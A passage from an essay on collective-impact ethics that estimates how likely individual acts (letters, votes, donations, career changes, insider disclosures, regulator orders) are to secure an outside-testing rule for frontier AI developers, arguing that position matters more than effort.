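Voters in safe states often feel that they have helped their candidate, and Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, thinks they are right. Her example is someone who votes for Hillary Clinton to get her into the White House. This voter doesn't expect one ballot to decide the election, but she believes that hers is a small, real step towards the result. Nefsky thinks it is a mistake to assume that an act which won't make a difference must be useless.

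She doesn't count superfluous contributions as help. Roughly, an act can help if having too few such acts could still be part of the reason the outcome doesn't happen. On her account, a letter supporting a bill that could still pass or fail can help even if it doesn't change any legislator's vote, but a letter sent after the bill has become law can't.

Nefsky also thinks that this kind of duty leaves people some freedom. She compares Ms. Lavish, who heats an indoor pool and takes her SUV out most Sundays for fun, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment and occasionally drives to the woods to hike. One of Green's trips may produce as much carbon as one of Lavish's, so if expected harm determines whether a trip is wrong, it seems that both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky concludes that people ought to hold back enough of the time, and that nobody can judge this from a single trip.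 Someone worried about AI could likewise do her part by writing to her representatives a few times a year, without having to justify every free evening she spends on something else.

This is a humane answer, and it explains why people who pitch in don't think they are being irrational, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two ways of pitching in. Someone with one free evening or $240 to spare still has to estimate chances to decide where it is likely to do the most good.

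### One subscription in $70 billion

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A $240-a-year subscription is about one 290-millionth of that. If each of the 2.5 million people the QuitGPT campaign claimed had been paying $240 a year, their subscriptions would total $600 million, or about 0.9% of the reported revenue.

The company also has buffers, such as the money it can raise from investors. But it must have triggers somewhere, as Hedden would say. Suppose, using assumed figures, that OpenAI will order a $1 billion data centre only if its revenue passes a certain level, and that its revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere in a $5 billion range around that level. The chance that one $240 subscription decides the order is then $240 / $5 billion, or about 1 in 21 million, so cancelling it reduces expected spending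 on data centres by $48. A smaller data centre also doesn't make a company test its models more carefully.

### Six acts compared

To compare acts fairly, the table uses the same outcome for each, a rule that outsiders must test a frontier developer's model before the developer runs its riskiest experiments. The rule could come from a new law or from an official who already has the power to impose it. The table estimates the chance that one act decides whether such a rule takes effect. A dagger (†) marks every number that is an assumption or depends on one.

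| Act | Cost | Lever | Plausible range | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal letter to an undecided legislator | An evening, worth $50† | One vote in Congress | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 million† | Whether the vote will be close |
| Vote for president | An hour, worth $25† | Who signs or vetoes the law | 1 in 600 million to 1 in 100 million† | Whether the candidates differ on AI |
| Donation to a campaign group | $240, the price of the subscription | The group's budget | 1 in 42 million to 1 in 4.2 million† | Whether the group achieves anything |
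| Career change into AI policy | $200,000 in lost pay† | Expert work on the rule | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000† | Who would have had the job otherwise |
| Insider's disclosure | Her job and shares, perhaps legal trouble | Evidence that outsiders lack | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100† | Whether she knows anything decisive |
| Regulator's order | A few days' work† | Legal power over the company | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2† | Whether the courts uphold it |

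The estimate for a letter multiplies three chances. Assuming each legislator in the Michigan experiment received 100 contacts, the 12-point rise in support comes to 0.12 points per contact, or about 1 in 830. A member of Congress hears from more people, so the table uses an assumed chance of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a letter changes her vote. The other two assumed chances are 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 that her vote decides the bill in her chamber, and 1 in 10 that the other chamber and the president then agree. The odds would be better for an issue that few people write about. 80,000 Hours observes that congressional offices hear from almost nobody on most issues, and that staff may take one personal letter as a sign that other people are worried too.

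The row for the vote uses the average and swing-state estimates from 2008, with an assumed 1 in 10 chance that the choice of president determines whether the rule takes effect. The row leaves out most of a vote's value, because a vote also influences everything else the president does.

For the donation, it assumes that a group spends $10 million a year and raises the chance of the rule by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. A donor who gives $240 is credited with a proportional share of that increase. Real groups have thresholds too, and money that lets a group hire its first lobbyist may do much more than the same sum added to a large reserve.

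Someone who changes careers is assumed to join 1,000 specialists who together raise the chance of the rule by ten percentage points. Her average share is 1 in 10,000, but she can claim all of it only if nobody else would have done her work. If the next applicant would have been 90% as good, her own effect is a tenth of that share. Venkatesh, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses pre-emption, in which someone else would have brought about the same result. This differs from having a tiny effect, because the work may be extremely important even when the individual worker has little influence over whether it gets done. Pre-emption also applies to an engineer who refuses to build something dangerous when a colleague is willing to take over.

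The range for the insider assumes a 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 chance that she knows something important, and a chance in the same range that officials act on it when they otherwise wouldn't have. Publicity alone isn't enough, since even Jacob Coxon's post has had no clear effect on any law.

These ranges are far too rough for fine comparisons. The ranges for a letter and a $240 donation overlap, and a slightly different assumption could put either ahead. The ranges are more useful for working out how valuable a person must think the rule is to justify acting. If writing a letter takes an evening valued at $50, it is worthwhile only if the rule is worth at least $5 billion to society at the pessimistic end of the range, or $50 million at the optimistic end. Someone who thinks AI might kill millions would accept either figure, while someone who thinks outside testing is mostly paperwork might reject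 both.

### Why position matters more than effort

In the table, a regulator who issues an order is at least 100,000 times as likely to decide the outcome as a citizen who writes a letter. The numbers are all assumptions, but even if the table overstates the regulator's chance tenfold and understates the citizen's a hundredfold, the regulator is still at least 100 times as likely to decide the outcome, for a few days' work.

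The difference comes from how many other people must agree before an act has an effect. A letter writer has to persuade a legislator, the legislator's vote has to decide a bill, and the bill has to get through the other chamber and past the president. Each step makes it much less likely that the letter will have an effect. An order goes directly to the company, and only a court can stop it.

However hard a person works, her letter has to go through the same steps. Ten letters are at most ten times as good as one, and probably much less than that if they all come from the same person. A career change can therefore be worthwhile even though it looks worse per dollar than a letter in the table. If each letter takes an evening worth $50, the $200,000 cost of a career change would cover 4,000 letters, but an office would stop reading them long before it received them all. A new job gives a person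 access to decisions that she couldn't influence from outside, however much she spent.

A person's position is unusually important in AI development because so few people know how to build the most advanced systems. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the cybersecurity test continue had a chance that no customer or voter had to prevent the Hugging Face attack. To use it, they needed to judge the alert differently, which didn't require exceptional hard work or bravery.

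People outside those positions can sometimes have an influence through someone they know. 80,000 Hours suggests that speaking openly may lead a friend to work on AI risk full time. If we also assume that a conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing that, it has between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding whether the testing rule takes effect. That is similar to the pessimistic half of the range for a letter, and a conversation over dinner costs nothing. Most people can't predict which of their friends will end up in an important job, so there is reason to talk to several.

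### Institutions act through individuals

One could object that the comparison credits the regulator with other people's work. She would have no chance without the voters, letter-writers and legislators behind the law, and perhaps an employee who supplied the evidence.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't mean that each of those people has a regulator's influence. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in the Senate and gets exactly 51. Each supporter is decisive, because the bill would have failed if any one of them had withheld their vote. If it gets 60, none of them is decisive, although together they passed it. So the effects of individuals don't add up to the effect of the group, and in a close vote their sum is far larger.

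Dividing the credit equally doesn't work either. Kagan takes an example from Parfit in which five people save 25 lives although four would have been enough. An equal share gives each rescuer credit for five lives, which suggests that the fifth rescuer should stay even if she could save somebody else by leaving. She should leave, because the other four will save all 25 without her. For the same reason, someone who wants an AI bill passed does little by writing to a senator who already sponsors it, and might do much more by writing to one who hasn't decided.

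People who work for a regulator may also doubt that their actions matter. A junior official may think her memo won't change her director's mind, and the director may think the courts will overturn the order anyway. If both do nothing for that reason, the company never receives the order. Their doubts are less justified than a voter's, because only a few people decide whether the memo leads to an order, and each of them has a real chance of changing the outcome.
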